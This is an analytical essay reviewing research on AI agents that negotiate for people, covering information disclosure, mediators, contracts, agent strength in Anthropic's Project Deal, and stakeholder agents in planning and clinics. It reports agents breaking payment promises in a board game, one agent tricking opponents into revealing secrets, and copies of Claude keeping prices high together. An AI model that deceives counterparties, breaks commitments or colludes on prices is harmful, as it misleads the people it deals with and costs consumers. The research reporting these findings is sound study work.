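An obvious remedy for the trouble private information causes is to make the agents reveal it. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Under the "least" rule, each agent knew only its own values. Under the "coarse" rule, it also learned something general about the other side, such as which of two goods the other side preferred. Under the "full" rule, it learned the other side's exact values. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own gain.

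A small market built using their method shows what can go wrong. Agent A has two apples and one orange, and agent B has one apple and two oranges. An apple is worth 45 to A and 95 to B, and an orange is worth 55 to A and 5 to B.

| Swap | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One apple for one orange | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Two apples for two oranges | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| One apple for two oranges | 65 | 85 | 150 |

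If A knows only that B prefers apples, swapping two for two is a natural proposal, and it gives the highest total. If A knows the exact values, it can see that B would still gain from trading both oranges for a single apple. Compared with the two-for-two swap, A then earns 45 more and B earns 95 less. There is no money in this market, so A can take a larger share only by keeping an apple that B values more than A does. If B could pay A in cash, they could make the full swap and negotiate the payment, as Coase would expect.

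Whether full information made this deal worse depends on how welfare is measured. The total gain falls from 200 to 150, but the worse-off party now gets 65 instead of 20, and the product of the two gains rises from 3,600 to 5,525. With more goods, the loss is harder to justify. If each agent had six of its plentiful fruit instead of two, A could demand six oranges for one apple. A would then gain 285 and B only 65, for a total of 350 instead of 600.

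Erdogan and colleagues measured welfare in these trades as the two agents' combined gains. GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7 per cent of the maximum with coarse information but only 90.8 per cent with full information. In markets where B had more room to exploit A, its agents made such selfish counter-offers more than twice as often, and B gained 11.1 points while A lost 22.5. But full information raised Claude Sonnet 5's result from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent, because the exact values helped it find good trades it had been missing.

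Full information did the most damage in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named one price, with no chance to revise it. Suppose a seller's cost is £40 and a buyer's value is £60, and both know this. Any price in between would suit them, so the seller may ask for £57 while the buyer offers £43, and they lose the trade. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 64.1 per cent of the possible gains with full information, down from 94.6 per cent without it. It still matched the right buyers and sellers, but they asked for too much. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem attributes lost trades to private information, so it is striking that disclosure made things worse here. This happened because the two sides could see how much there was to divide but still had no guidance on how to divide it.

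Erdogan and colleagues had one buyer and one seller haggle over a single item, and scored each outcome with a version of the Nash product that is 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal. With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70 to 93 per cent, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about the score of a 94-to-6 split. Longer talks helped, and with six messages, seven of the ten models did better overall with full information than with coarse information.

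Disclosure is also more useful in complicated trades. When there were ten kinds of goods instead of two, full information improved the results of nine of the ten models and made little difference to the other. Contracts in planning and procurement may have dozens of terms, and agents that know too little about each other's priorities would miss many good combinations of them. The case for vague information is therefore strongest when the deal is simple.

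### A mediator that needs to know everything

A mediator could use exact values without passing them on. To test this, Erdogan and colleagues took 30 two-good markets in which B had more room to exploit A, and added a mediator, another copy of the same model instructed to maximise the two parties' total gains. The mediator proposed a trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it.

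When the agents talked directly, all four models in this comparison achieved higher total gains with coarse information than with full. Coarse information was enough for the agents to identify the right goods, and it gave them less opportunity to work out how far they could push the other side. The mediator did best with full information, coming close to the maximum, but with least or coarse information it did worse than direct talks. This mediator had to build a proposal from what it knew at the start, while agents talking directly can ask questions and try out offers.

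This test was small, and its result for direct talks doesn't always hold. In the main experiment, which used the same kind of market, three models did better with full information. The mediator also had a different goal and rules from the negotiators, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from who held the information.

The parties may also disagree about whether to use a mediator. In the small fruit market, a mediator that maximises the total would propose trading two apples for two oranges. A would accept, since 20 is better than nothing, but could hope for 65 in direct talks with full information. An agent in A's position therefore has a good reason to refuse mediation if it has the choice.

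### Contracts that agents write for themselves

Some deals that would benefit both parties depend on promises. If one party has to pay now and the other delivers later, the first may refuse because the second could break its word. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a grid of red, blue and neutral green squares, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Each player has two green chips, and the rest are all red for one player and all blue for the other. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and every chip left over earns 5.

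The players can promise to pay for each other's moves. Without contracts, the six models broke 32 per cent of these promises on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model. The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, another model turned the agreement into a short program that transferred a chip when a player reached a listed square. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model decided at each move whether it applied.

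The coded contracts raised the players' combined score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with a coded contract, 61 per cent without a contract, and 46 per cent with an ordinary-language contract. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, but usually left out at least one square the players needed. The agents then made fewer additional trades, often citing the contract as a reason they didn't need any.

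On other boards, only red could finish alone, so without a deal red would score 70 points and blue would score nothing. If red paid for one of blue's moves and blue paid for two of red's, both would gain, with red scoring 75 and blue 65. Without contracts, no model found a deal on any of these boards that left both players better off than going alone. Coded contracts raised blue's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to red's. About half of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of the other's moves, which gave red no reward for helping. An agent for red that followed its instructions strictly should have asked for more or declined.

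Another kind of contract let the players share the 20 points for finishing. On these unequal boards, 39 per cent of such contracts gave points to only one player. Wyse and colleagues report both the players' combined score and how unequally it was divided. The game involves only the two players, so it cannot show whether more reliable contracts would also make bargains that harm outsiders more reliable. The models are fairly old, and most played each board only once with each kind of contract.

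### Training agents to look for a shared solution

All of these agents had general-purpose training and got their goals from their instructions. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model, Qwen3-14B, to negotiate towards an aim they call Collective Agency. It roughly means increasing everyone's ability to act and flourish, and it combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.

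In each discussion, two copies of the model took opposing positions, such as cutting costs and improving quality, on one of 1,100 invented dilemmas. They had up to seven turns to agree. A second AI model then scored their solution out of 5 for Collective Agency, and discussions that ended without agreement scored 0. The training made the model more likely to repeat what it had said in the highest-scoring discussions.

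During training, the rate of agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent. In comparisons where GPT-5.2 gave a consistent verdict, it rated the trained model's way of resolving conflicts above the original model's 57 to 63 per cent of the time. A model trained for the same aim without negotiation was worse at resolving conflicts than the original, and tended to give high-minded but impractical answers. The improvement therefore seems to have come at least partly from practice against an opposing view.

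The scoring also rewards agents for giving in. Any failure to agree scores 0, so an agent does better by accepting a poor compromise than by holding out for its side. The researchers did not measure how well each solution served the two positions. Each agent always trained with a copy of itself that had the same cooperative instructions. An agent trained this way might do badly for its client against one of Sarker and colleagues' hard bargainers.

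This is the only one of these studies whose measure could include outsiders, because benevolence covers other people's well-being. But an AI judge decides how much outsiders matter, and nobody checks what happens to them. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which somebody else is in prison. One agent defends the client's confidentiality and the other argues for justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily, and GPT-5.2 preferred this to the original model's answer. Both agents can accept that solution, but if the client refuses to confess, the prisoner stays in prison.

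## Do parties with stronger agents take the gains?

In the river example, downstream residents who have an agent but no right must pay for plan C. A better agent could save them up to 6 without changing what anybody builds. Weak agents can also reduce the total by missing good deals or accepting bad ones. The difference between shifting gains and reducing them matters when judging remedies, because a transfer from poor tenants to rich landlords leaves the total unchanged.

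### Opus and Haiku in the same market

Project Deal, the marketplace for Anthropic employees, included a hidden experiment on this question. Anthropic recruited 69 people and ran their market four times in parallel, with the same goods and instructions. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Nobody could intervene once trading began. Participants exchanged goods according to the results of only one of the all-Opus markets, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They learned which market counted only after answering a survey about all four.

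Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users in the mixed markets. Anthropic assigned the models at random there, so Opus users did not do better simply because they owned nicer things. When the same item sold in more than one market, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are sizeable differences given the median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

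One published comparison probably overstates the gap. Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average and Opus buyers $18.63. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic estimated for the same item, so much of it probably arose because the goods sold were different. Anthropic adds that even the same-item estimates could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

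The price differences are transfers, since the buyer paid the extra $27 that the seller received for the bike. The two additional deals look more like new value, because a deal should benefit both sides. But only one person can buy a given snowboard, so Opus agents may have made some deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The experiment therefore supports the claim that weaker agents get a smaller share of the gains more strongly than the claim that they reduce the total.

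Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who gave this instruction sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. Instructions also mattered less than the model in Anthropic's Project Swap.

### Why the losers did not notice

In the survey, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

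Part of the explanation may be that a price can be fair without being the best available. One lab-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus, and someone who didn't know what such a ruby should cost could reasonably call both prices fair. The sums were also small. The average participant in the real market sold 2.7 items and bought as many, so by Anthropic's estimates, worse prices from a weaker agent would have cost them about $14 over the whole week. What they got, such as a bike or a plush dog, probably mattered more to them than the $14.

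The survey was also too small to reliably detect a preference. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred what they got with Opus. At least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus results for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true share was 17 in 28, a survey of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in six. So some people may have noticed the better results, even though they did not rate individual deals as fairer. Noticing would be harder in an ordinary market, where people would see only one outcome instead of four.

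The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading second-hand goods with colleagues they would meet at the handover. One asked for an agent that would not seem like a haggler. Their results are weak evidence of how a letting company's agent would treat a tenant. The experiment also assigned agents at random, so everyone had the same chance of getting a strong one. Outside the experiment, the richer side will more often have the stronger agent, so the losses would fall repeatedly on the same people.

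*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern with other companies' models. Agents negotiated over electronics, cars and houses, and users of weaker agents lost significant amounts of money to users of stronger ones. According to t3n's *Preisverhandlungen mit KI-Agent*, OpenAI's o3 did best overall, while GPT-3.5, the oldest model, earned the least as a seller and spent the most as a buyer. However, the goods were imaginary and the models are old.

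A stronger model does not always take a larger share. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between a seller and a shop, model capability explained about two thirds of the variation in how much of the possible joint profit the two sides achieved. How they split that profit depended more on other things than on capability, including which company had made the model.

### Warm and dominant agents

A person can also gain an advantage by instructing an agent well. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a contest at MIT with 278 people from more than 40 countries and more than 180,000 negotiations. Entrants wrote, tried out and revised prompts for negotiating agents. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice to negotiate the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The chair negotiation covered only price, while the contracts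 had several terms that the agents could trade against one another.

GPT-4.5 scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own. Warm agents earned more for themselves, created more joint value in the contract negotiations and left the other side more satisfied. They did so by reaching agreement more often. In negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and did not create significantly more joint value. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their talks failed more often. When price was the only issue, they claimed more value on average, even counting the failed talks.

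A dominant agent can benefit its client while reducing the total value the two sides receive, as in this invented example. Suppose each deal is worth 100 in total. A warm agent reaches agreement 90 per cent of the time and keeps 45, so its client gets 40.5 on average and the other side gets 49.5. A dominant agent reaches agreement 75 per cent of the time and keeps 55, so its client gets 41.25 on average and the other side gets 33.75. The client has a small reason to prefer the dominant agent, which brings it 0.75 more but lowers the combined average from 90 to 75.

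The agent that tricked its opponents into revealing secrets came in the bottom 12 per cent for the other side's satisfaction. This hurt its position because the competition ranked agents on satisfaction as well as money, but a landlord who will never deal with the same tenant again might not care whether the tenant is satisfied. The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations used a less worrying method, working out both sides' priorities before the talks and keeping this analysis to itself. It also came in the top 1 per cent for joint value and second for the other side's satisfaction, so some kinds of skill can benefit both parties.

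Vaccaro and colleagues did not assign the styles at random, so prompts that differed in warmth may also have differed in other ways. AI models supplied the satisfaction ratings, although these correlated reasonably well with people's ratings (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). The agents had no history with one another, and a reputation for friendliness or deceit might matter more if agents dealt with each other repeatedly.

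These results seem to conflict with Project Deal, where instructions hardly mattered. The most likely reason for the difference is that its agents got their instructions from interviews of less than ten minutes, while the competitors spent days refining theirs. If so, ordinary users would gain little by adding "be tough" to a prompt, but a firm that employs specialists to write and test its prompts could gain a lot.

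### A new model that nobody uses

Public authorities might respond to unequal agents by changing market rules. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) describe how a new model can disrupt such rules even if nobody uses the model. As in Madmon and Tennenholtz's example, Alice and Bob each choose an AI model to represent them. A regulator who knows how every pair of models performs sets the rules, such as what the agents know about each other and how long they may bargain.

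In one example, Alice and Bob's agents take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1, and delay reduces what each side receives. The regulator wants the fairest division. If *p* is Alice's agreed share, fairness is 1 − 4(*p* − 0.5)², so an even split scores 1 and a 60–40 split scores 0.96. Four models are available at first, and then Alice releases a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's result | Bob's result | Fairness |
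|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After it, with the old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After it, with the new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, Alice would use the new model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fairness would fall. The regulator therefore switches to rules that tell each agent how much delay costs the other side. Alice and Bob then both prefer older models, so nobody uses the new one, but Alice still gains 0.03 and Bob loses 0.04. Shapira and colleagues call this a "Poisoned Apple" effect. The total barely changes, from 0.99 to 0.98, so almost all the harm comes from how it is divided. Switching was still the regulator's better choice, because Bob would have had only 0.40 if the rules had stayed the same.

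Shapira and colleagues examined how common this is, using records of about 80,000 bargaining, trade and persuasion games between 13 models. They started from every possible set of available models and added each missing one in turn, which gave 53,079 hypothetical releases for each type of game and each regulatory aim, fairness or efficiency. Many releases helped one party and hurt the other, and in up to about three in ten of those cases nobody used the new model. After 43 to 53 per cent of releases, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best. New models often helped a regulator who wanted efficiency but frequently hurt one who wanted fairness.

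Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining with fairness as the aim, its share of the cases where one party gained and the other lost rose from 25.0 to 40.6 per cent. In persuasion with efficiency as the aim, the share rose from 18.3 to 35.7 per cent. With eight possible sets of rules and four models, a regulator that can ban one model has 40 options instead of eight. A model release can then shift the best choice to a very different combination of rules and bans. The effect usually became rarer again once the regulator could ban many models.

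This is a weaker argument against bans than it may seem. A regulator can always ignore extra options, so the power to ban never lowers its own score for a given set of models. In the example, it could ban Gemini 1.5 Pro and return to the original result. The finding is that a regulator that pursues one overall measure may unintentionally move money between the parties.

The study also assumes that Alice, Bob and the regulator know all the average results and respond to tiny differences between them. Each average comes from about 17 games, because the games are spread over 169 pairings of models and 28 sets of rules. Chance could easily reorder two sets of rules whose scores differ by 0.01, so some of the switches may not reflect real differences between the models. The models are out of date, and nobody has observed the effect in a real market. Still, a regulator who sets rules for AI agents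 should expect to review those rules often.

### Agents for people who cannot pay

Krier models publicly funded basic agents on public defenders, who represent people unable to afford a lawyer. He expects such agents to cost little as the technology becomes cheaper. *Private Again* (2026) also cites legal aid and *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 case in which the US Supreme Court required states to provide lawyers for poor defendants facing serious charges. It argues that if agents protect their users from sellers who discriminate between customers, the discrimination will concentrate on people without agents. Large platforms could be required to offer free agents.

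But the right to a lawyer that *Gideon* gave defendants does not guarantee them one as good as the prosecutor. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people who work in American public defence, where caseloads are overwhelming and resources are scarce. AI agents should not run short of time in the same way. A government could still save money by supplying a cheap model, and its users would then be in roughly the same position as Haiku's users in Project Deal, who had a free and competent agent that got them worse prices.

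*Agentic Inequality* (2025) asks how good a public agent would need to be, and whether a government should run its own or subsidise private ones. When two parties haggle over a price, how good the public agent needs to be depends on the other side's agent, so it would have to improve whenever the best private ones did. A fixed standard makes more sense where the main danger is a blunder. A tenant whose agent can spot a ruinous clause in a lease is much better off even if the landlord's agent is cleverer.

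For many purposes, people with agents should also be compared with people who have none. Vaccaro told the Financial Times, as reported by NDTV Profit, that these tools could give negotiating expertise to people who cannot afford a professional, but could widen the gap if the best ones go mainly to the wealthy. Both could happen at once if a poor tenant got better terms than before but landlords took most of the new gains.

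Krier also proposes giving people vouchers, as Sweden does for schools. The vouchers would be generous for matters such as legal representation and health care, but would not cover disputes about garage parking. Alternatively, everyone could receive an allowance of computing power to spend as they liked. Either arrangement lets people choose their own agent, which works well only if they can recognise a good one. Project Deal's participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, so a company could accept the vouchers, supply a cheap model and receive few complaints.

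Spending more on agents can also be wasteful when both sides do it. By Project Deal's estimates, upgrading the seller from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68, and upgrading the buyer lowers it by $2.45, so the price rises by only 23 cents if both upgrade. Suppose the better model costs an extra $2 per deal. Each side gains by upgrading whatever the other does, but together they spend $4 and the price barely changes. The two sides together would benefit only if the upgrades led to more deals or better-matched ones. A public subsidy for both sides could therefore pay for upgrades whose effects on price nearly cancel out, while a subsidy for the weaker side alone would at least change who gets the money.

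### The same model for both sides

Giving both parties the same model would avoid that contest and remove the gap that Project Deal measured. But one party could still have better-written instructions, greater wealth or more favourable default rights. A shared model may also perform better in one role than the other. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of bargaining agents, all 13 models won more of the available gains as sellers than as buyers.

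Requiring everyone to use a basic model would prevent one side from having a better agent, but Liang and Xu's results suggest the parties would have about 8 per cent less to divide. If a regulator required a strong model instead, the model's maker would gain a lot of business. Competing sellers using the same model could also keep prices high, as four copies of Claude did in Lee's study.

A less drastic idea is to match agents of similar ability. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions proposals for credentials that would let people restrict their agent to dealing with similarly capable ones, but suggests that an easy solution is unlikely. In Project Deal's mixed markets, this would have protected Haiku users from Opus agents but also cut them off from about half the goods. Matching also wouldn't help someone who needs a particular flat, because they have to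 deal with whatever agent its landlord uses. It would suit markets with many similar sellers, where people already have some protection because they can go elsewhere.

### Telling people how good their agent is

Disclosure should help if people cannot judge their agents from experience. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Project Swap's researchers compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price, and with professionals who must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest agents may need similar certification and a test of whether each agent has understood its client.

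Testers can measure at least some of the differences between agents. In *TERMS-Bench*, the choice of agent explained two to eight times as much of the variation in results as the type of opponent did, so an agent's rating against one set of opponents should help predict its results against another. A single number could still mislead, because agents also differ in speed. ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro settled in about two rounds and scored 0.55 for the gains it won as a seller making the first offer, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75. Someone who must sell a car by Friday may prefer the quicker agent. A useful label would give the share of talks that end in a deal, the average result counting failed talks as zero, and the time taken.

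The label should go to the agent's own user but not automatically to the other side, which could use it to find weak opponents and push them harder. The label would do little for people who learn that their agent is weak but cannot afford a better one, so disclosure works best alongside a subsidy.

Providers could also show users how much money they lose by using a weaker agent. Anthropic in effect did this for its employees by running the same market with different models. A provider could rerun a sample of its users' negotiations with a stronger model and report the difference in price, if the other parties' agents agreed to take part. Somebody else should check the figures, since the provider would usually be selling the stronger model too.

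## What trials on planning and public services show

Researchers who test agents on public decisions have to choose where the agents' preferences come from, who judges the outcome and what to compare it with, because a decision such as a new street layout has no price and affects people who never used an agent. In a bike sale, by contrast, a provider can rerun the sale with a stronger agent and report the difference in pounds. The researchers' choices can matter more than the scores. If a language model invents the residents' preferences and then marks the result, a high score may show only that the model is consistent.

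### Streets in Montreal

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) starts with people's own judgments of streets. In one study, 12 participants evaluated 20 Montreal streets, shown from 60 viewpoints. In another, 28 residents gave interviews, then rated and ranked pictures of streets, partly in small groups. They agreed more about some features that are easy to see in a picture than about whether a street was inclusive. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but didn't resolve other disagreements.

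Researchers in the city also worked with 35 residents, including wheelchair users, seniors, LGBTQIA2+ people and immigrants. Wheelchair users differed most from the others on accessibility and practicality. LGBTQIA2+ participants cared more about inclusion and liveliness, and seniors cared more about security. Discussion helped when someone lacked a fact, such as the height of a kerb, but helped much less when people wanted different things. An average can hide such differences. If nine people rate a street 8 out of 10 for accessibility and a wheelchair user who cannot use it rates it 1, the average is still 7.3.

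The researchers then piloted a bargaining procedure that accounted for the budget. Role-played agents represented the groups, a neutral mediator helped them agree on a package, and the designs were scored using a public rubric. The negotiated package raised the total score by about a sixth and the worst-off group's score by about a fifth, compared with the best starting design.

This invented example shows how such a procedure can work. A council has £100,000 to spend on a street, and the rubric gives each group these points for each possible change.

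| Change | Cost | Wheelchair users | Seniors | LGBTQIA2+ residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-free crossings | £40,000 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lighting | £30,000 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Benches | £30,000 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Murals | £20,000 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Trees | £50,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The starting design has trees, benches and murals. It uses the whole budget and gives the groups 2, 5 and 6 points. The wheelchair users' agent proposes replacing the trees with crossings, which changes the scores to 5, 5 and 4. The LGBTQIA2+ residents' agent then proposes replacing the benches with lighting, which costs the same and raises its own group's score from 4 to 5 without changing the others. The mediator checks that the package fits the budget and accepts it, because no other affordable package gives the worst-off group as high a score. The total rises from 13 to 15, and the lowest score from 2 to 5. A mediator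 that aimed only for the highest total would have kept the benches and dropped the murals, for scores of 6, 8 and 3.

A single planner with a spreadsheet could find the same package by trying all 32 combinations of the five changes. The gains over the starting design may therefore come simply from having more options rather than from bargaining. A fairer comparison would be with the best package one planner could find under the same budget and rubric.

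A more serious problem with the Montreal pilot is that the same rubric guided the bargaining and judged the result. Agents that bargain for points tend to gain points, whether or not people like the resulting street. In the invented example, if the seniors really valued the trees at 5 points instead of 2, the starting design would be worth 16 points and the negotiated package only 15, so the rubric would have recorded an improvement when the design had become worse. Asking the 35 residents to choose between the two designs without knowing which was which would have been a much better test.

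*Bargaining Over Bias* simulates 20 stakeholders negotiating over how an AI system should balance accuracy against fairness, a choice designers usually make by themselves. A procedure that combined a median with Nash bargaining produced about 60 per cent more social welfare, but the paper defines welfare as the satisfaction of these stakeholders and distinguishes it from what later happens to the groups the system affects.

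Residents did judge the results in another part of Mushkani's work. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped collect 634 ideas about what makes a public space inclusive, which the project reduced to six criteria. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of computer-generated pictures, and Mushkani used their choices to adjust an image generator towards local tastes. In a workshop, residents compared the adjusted model's pictures with those of the original. They preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100.

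Residents thus preferred the adjusted model's images in 70 per cent of the clear choices but only a third of all the judgements. Mushkani thinks a city should treat the neutral answers as a reason for further discussion instead of forcing them into a single score. That is sensible, although some residents may have answered "neutral" because the pictures looked too alike. An advocate agent that counted neutral answers as agreement would claim far more support than it had. The experiment shows that AI can learn some local preferences from people, but it did not test whether agents would use them well in a negotiation, because the image generator did not bargain with anyone.

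### Stakeholder agents in a clinic

A clinic can book appointments close together, which keeps the doctor busy but makes patients wait, or it can leave gaps. Scheduling software can choose between these only after somebody has decided how much each kind of delay matters. Suppose a tight schedule makes patients wait 120 minutes in total and never leaves the doctor idle, while a looser one cuts waiting to 40 minutes but leaves the doctor idle for 50. With a weight of 0.40 on waiting and 0.60 on idle time, the looser schedule has the lower weighted total, 46 against 48. With weights of 0.35 and 0.65, the tight schedule has the lower total, 42 against 46.5. A small change in the weights can therefore triple the time patients wait.

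Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested whether agents could supply such weights. They used three agents, each with a role description that stressed a different goal: prompt access for patients for the intake agent, a sustainable workload for the provider agent, and efficient use of the clinic for the scheduler agent. All three ran on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime on a scale from 1 to 9.

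The researchers wrote ten clinic descriptions and altered them to test whether the agents' ratings would change. One version added 25 to 40 minutes to the average wait. Another set the clock up to two hours later and added 35 to 55 minutes of expected overtime. The agents' first ratings responded to these changes and differed by role, as one would hope.

The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In some trials they saw only each other's scores, and in others they also exchanged short arguments and objections. For comparison, Boresta and colleagues used a formula that moved every score 35 per cent of the way towards the group's average in each round. The formula preserved the differences between roles, but discussion could erase or even reverse them. A reversal would mean, for example, that the provider agent gave overtime *less* relative importance than the other agents did.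 Discussion could also weaken the agents' response to conditions in the clinic.

Averaging did well partly because the formula can narrow the gap between the agents' scores but cannot reverse it. If the intake agent gives waiting a 9 and the other two give it a 5, three rounds of averaging bring the scores to about 7.1 and 6.0. Still, the comparison shows that the agents did something other than find a middle position when they talked. A manager who saw only the final ratings might have mistaken them for a negotiated compromise between patients and staff, when the agents had stopped representing either group.

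*Fair Agents* (2026) cites a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while fixed voting and averaging rules tended to favour the highest overall benefit. A public body that wants to protect a small group may therefore have reason to use a mediator, but it should keep a record of the agents' original positions so that anyone can see what the discussion changed.

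In a second, less successful experiment, agents speaking for patients, doctors and operations staff chose between pairs of plans for an emergency department. The plans differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The agents' choices depended largely on which plan was presented first. After the researchers accounted for the order, the plans' waiting times and opening hours helped predict the agents' choices on new pairs for only two of the six combinations of model and role.

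Boresta and colleagues also measured how much this uncertainty could change decisions. They compared the best option under the agents' average weights with a cautious option, chosen to limit the damage across a plausible range of true weights. The two methods gave different schedules in 10 of 16 outpatient comparisons and different plans in 5 of 6 emergency department comparisons. The invented clinic above shows why. If the agents' average weight on waiting is 0.37, the tight schedule looks better. If the weight could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.44, the looser schedule is safer, because its worst possible total is 47, compared with 52.8 for the tight schedule.

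No patient, doctor or manager supplied these preferences. Boresta and colleagues say they tested only whether the agents were consistent, not whether they agreed with real people. Larger models may also keep to their roles better. But the checks are easy to run, and any hospital planning to use such agents could at least swap the order of the options and see whether the answer changes.

### From simulated residents to a shared table

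Earlier planning studies simulated the public as well as its representatives. *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, a 2024 paper from Tsinghua University, describes a system in which one agent drew up a land-use plan and thousands of others played residents with different backgrounds. In each round, a few residents discussed the plan while the rest listened, and the planner then revised it. In tests on two areas of Beijing, the system's plans scored higher than those of human experts on measures such as access to services and resident satisfaction. Because the residents were simulated, the satisfaction score is reliable only if the model gave them realistic needs.

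*Mediators* (Gao, 2025), a later project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets people play a board game with AI agents on an interactive table. The game is based on real cases of urban development. Players with different values balance quick gains against the city's long-term resilience and decide when to cooperate. The agents learn strategies by playing repeatedly and receiving rewards, use language models to negotiate in ordinary language, and get relevant background documents from a search tool. They can also play without people to explore possible outcomes.

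This arrangement could help people notice a coalition or an objection they had not expected. A resident who takes part can also correct an agent that misunderstands the neighbourhood, which the simulated residents of Beijing could not do. But the strategies the agents learn are only as realistic as the game's rewards. If the game gives a developer no points for its reputation, the trained agent will ignore reputation, while a real developer with another application next year might care about it. Gao offers the game as a way for planners and the public to explore how different values shape a city, which is a more modest use than letting the agents choose what to build.

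### Use by public bodies

Public officials have begun to discuss such systems. The University of Birmingham's *Agents Who Argue* describes a workshop on 1 July 2025 where researchers, technologists and people from the public sector proposed further work on AI companions for public-service workers, simulations of future social conditions, maps of how political stakeholders influence one another, and ways to judge when AI reasoning is safe and appropriate in legal decisions. The workshop did not hand any decision to agents, and neither the Montreal pilot nor the clinic experiments settled a real case.

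Governments have gone further in using AI to analyse consultation responses. In 2025 the British government's Consult tool sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and officials checked its work. This was closer to a real decision than any of the trials with stakeholder agents, but the tool represented no party and the opinions came from actual respondents. The task is also much easier, because an official can compare a summary with the responses it summarises, whereas a simulated resident's objection may not match anything a real resident has said.

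An agent could influence a binding decision without any formal role in it. If a planning officer writes a favourable report on plan B because simulated neighbours accepted it, the committee that legally makes the decision may never learn that the report relied on a simulation. Mushkani proposes a public right to know when AI affects decisions about public space, along with ways to challenge the result and logs that preserve disagreements. A log would let the committee see which views came from real neighbours and which were simulated.

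### Do simulated residents match real ones?

How well an agent represents a person depends on what it knows about them. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University gave language models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The agents predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic details did noticeably worse. This is good evidence that long interviews help, but survey answers differ from negotiating positions. In Anthropic's Project Swap, where people talked to Claude for only five minutes, the agents judged people's taste in books much less well.

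Politicians may be easier to imitate than residents. One system that models individual legislators predicted their votes with 91.8 per cent accuracy, partly because party members often follow their leaders. Most residents have no party leader to follow and no voting record on issues such as bus lanes.

Boresta and colleagues cite several reasons for doubt. Yuan Gao and colleagues found that models' behaviour in a strategic game could differ markedly from people's, and warned against using models in place of human participants. In simulated political debates, agents drifted from their assigned characters towards the model's own default positions. Groups of agents also converged more than groups of people did. Wang and colleagues' results on rating options for a decision were more encouraging. Ordinary models were only moderately accurate when judged against human experts, but they came close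 to expert level after training on the task.

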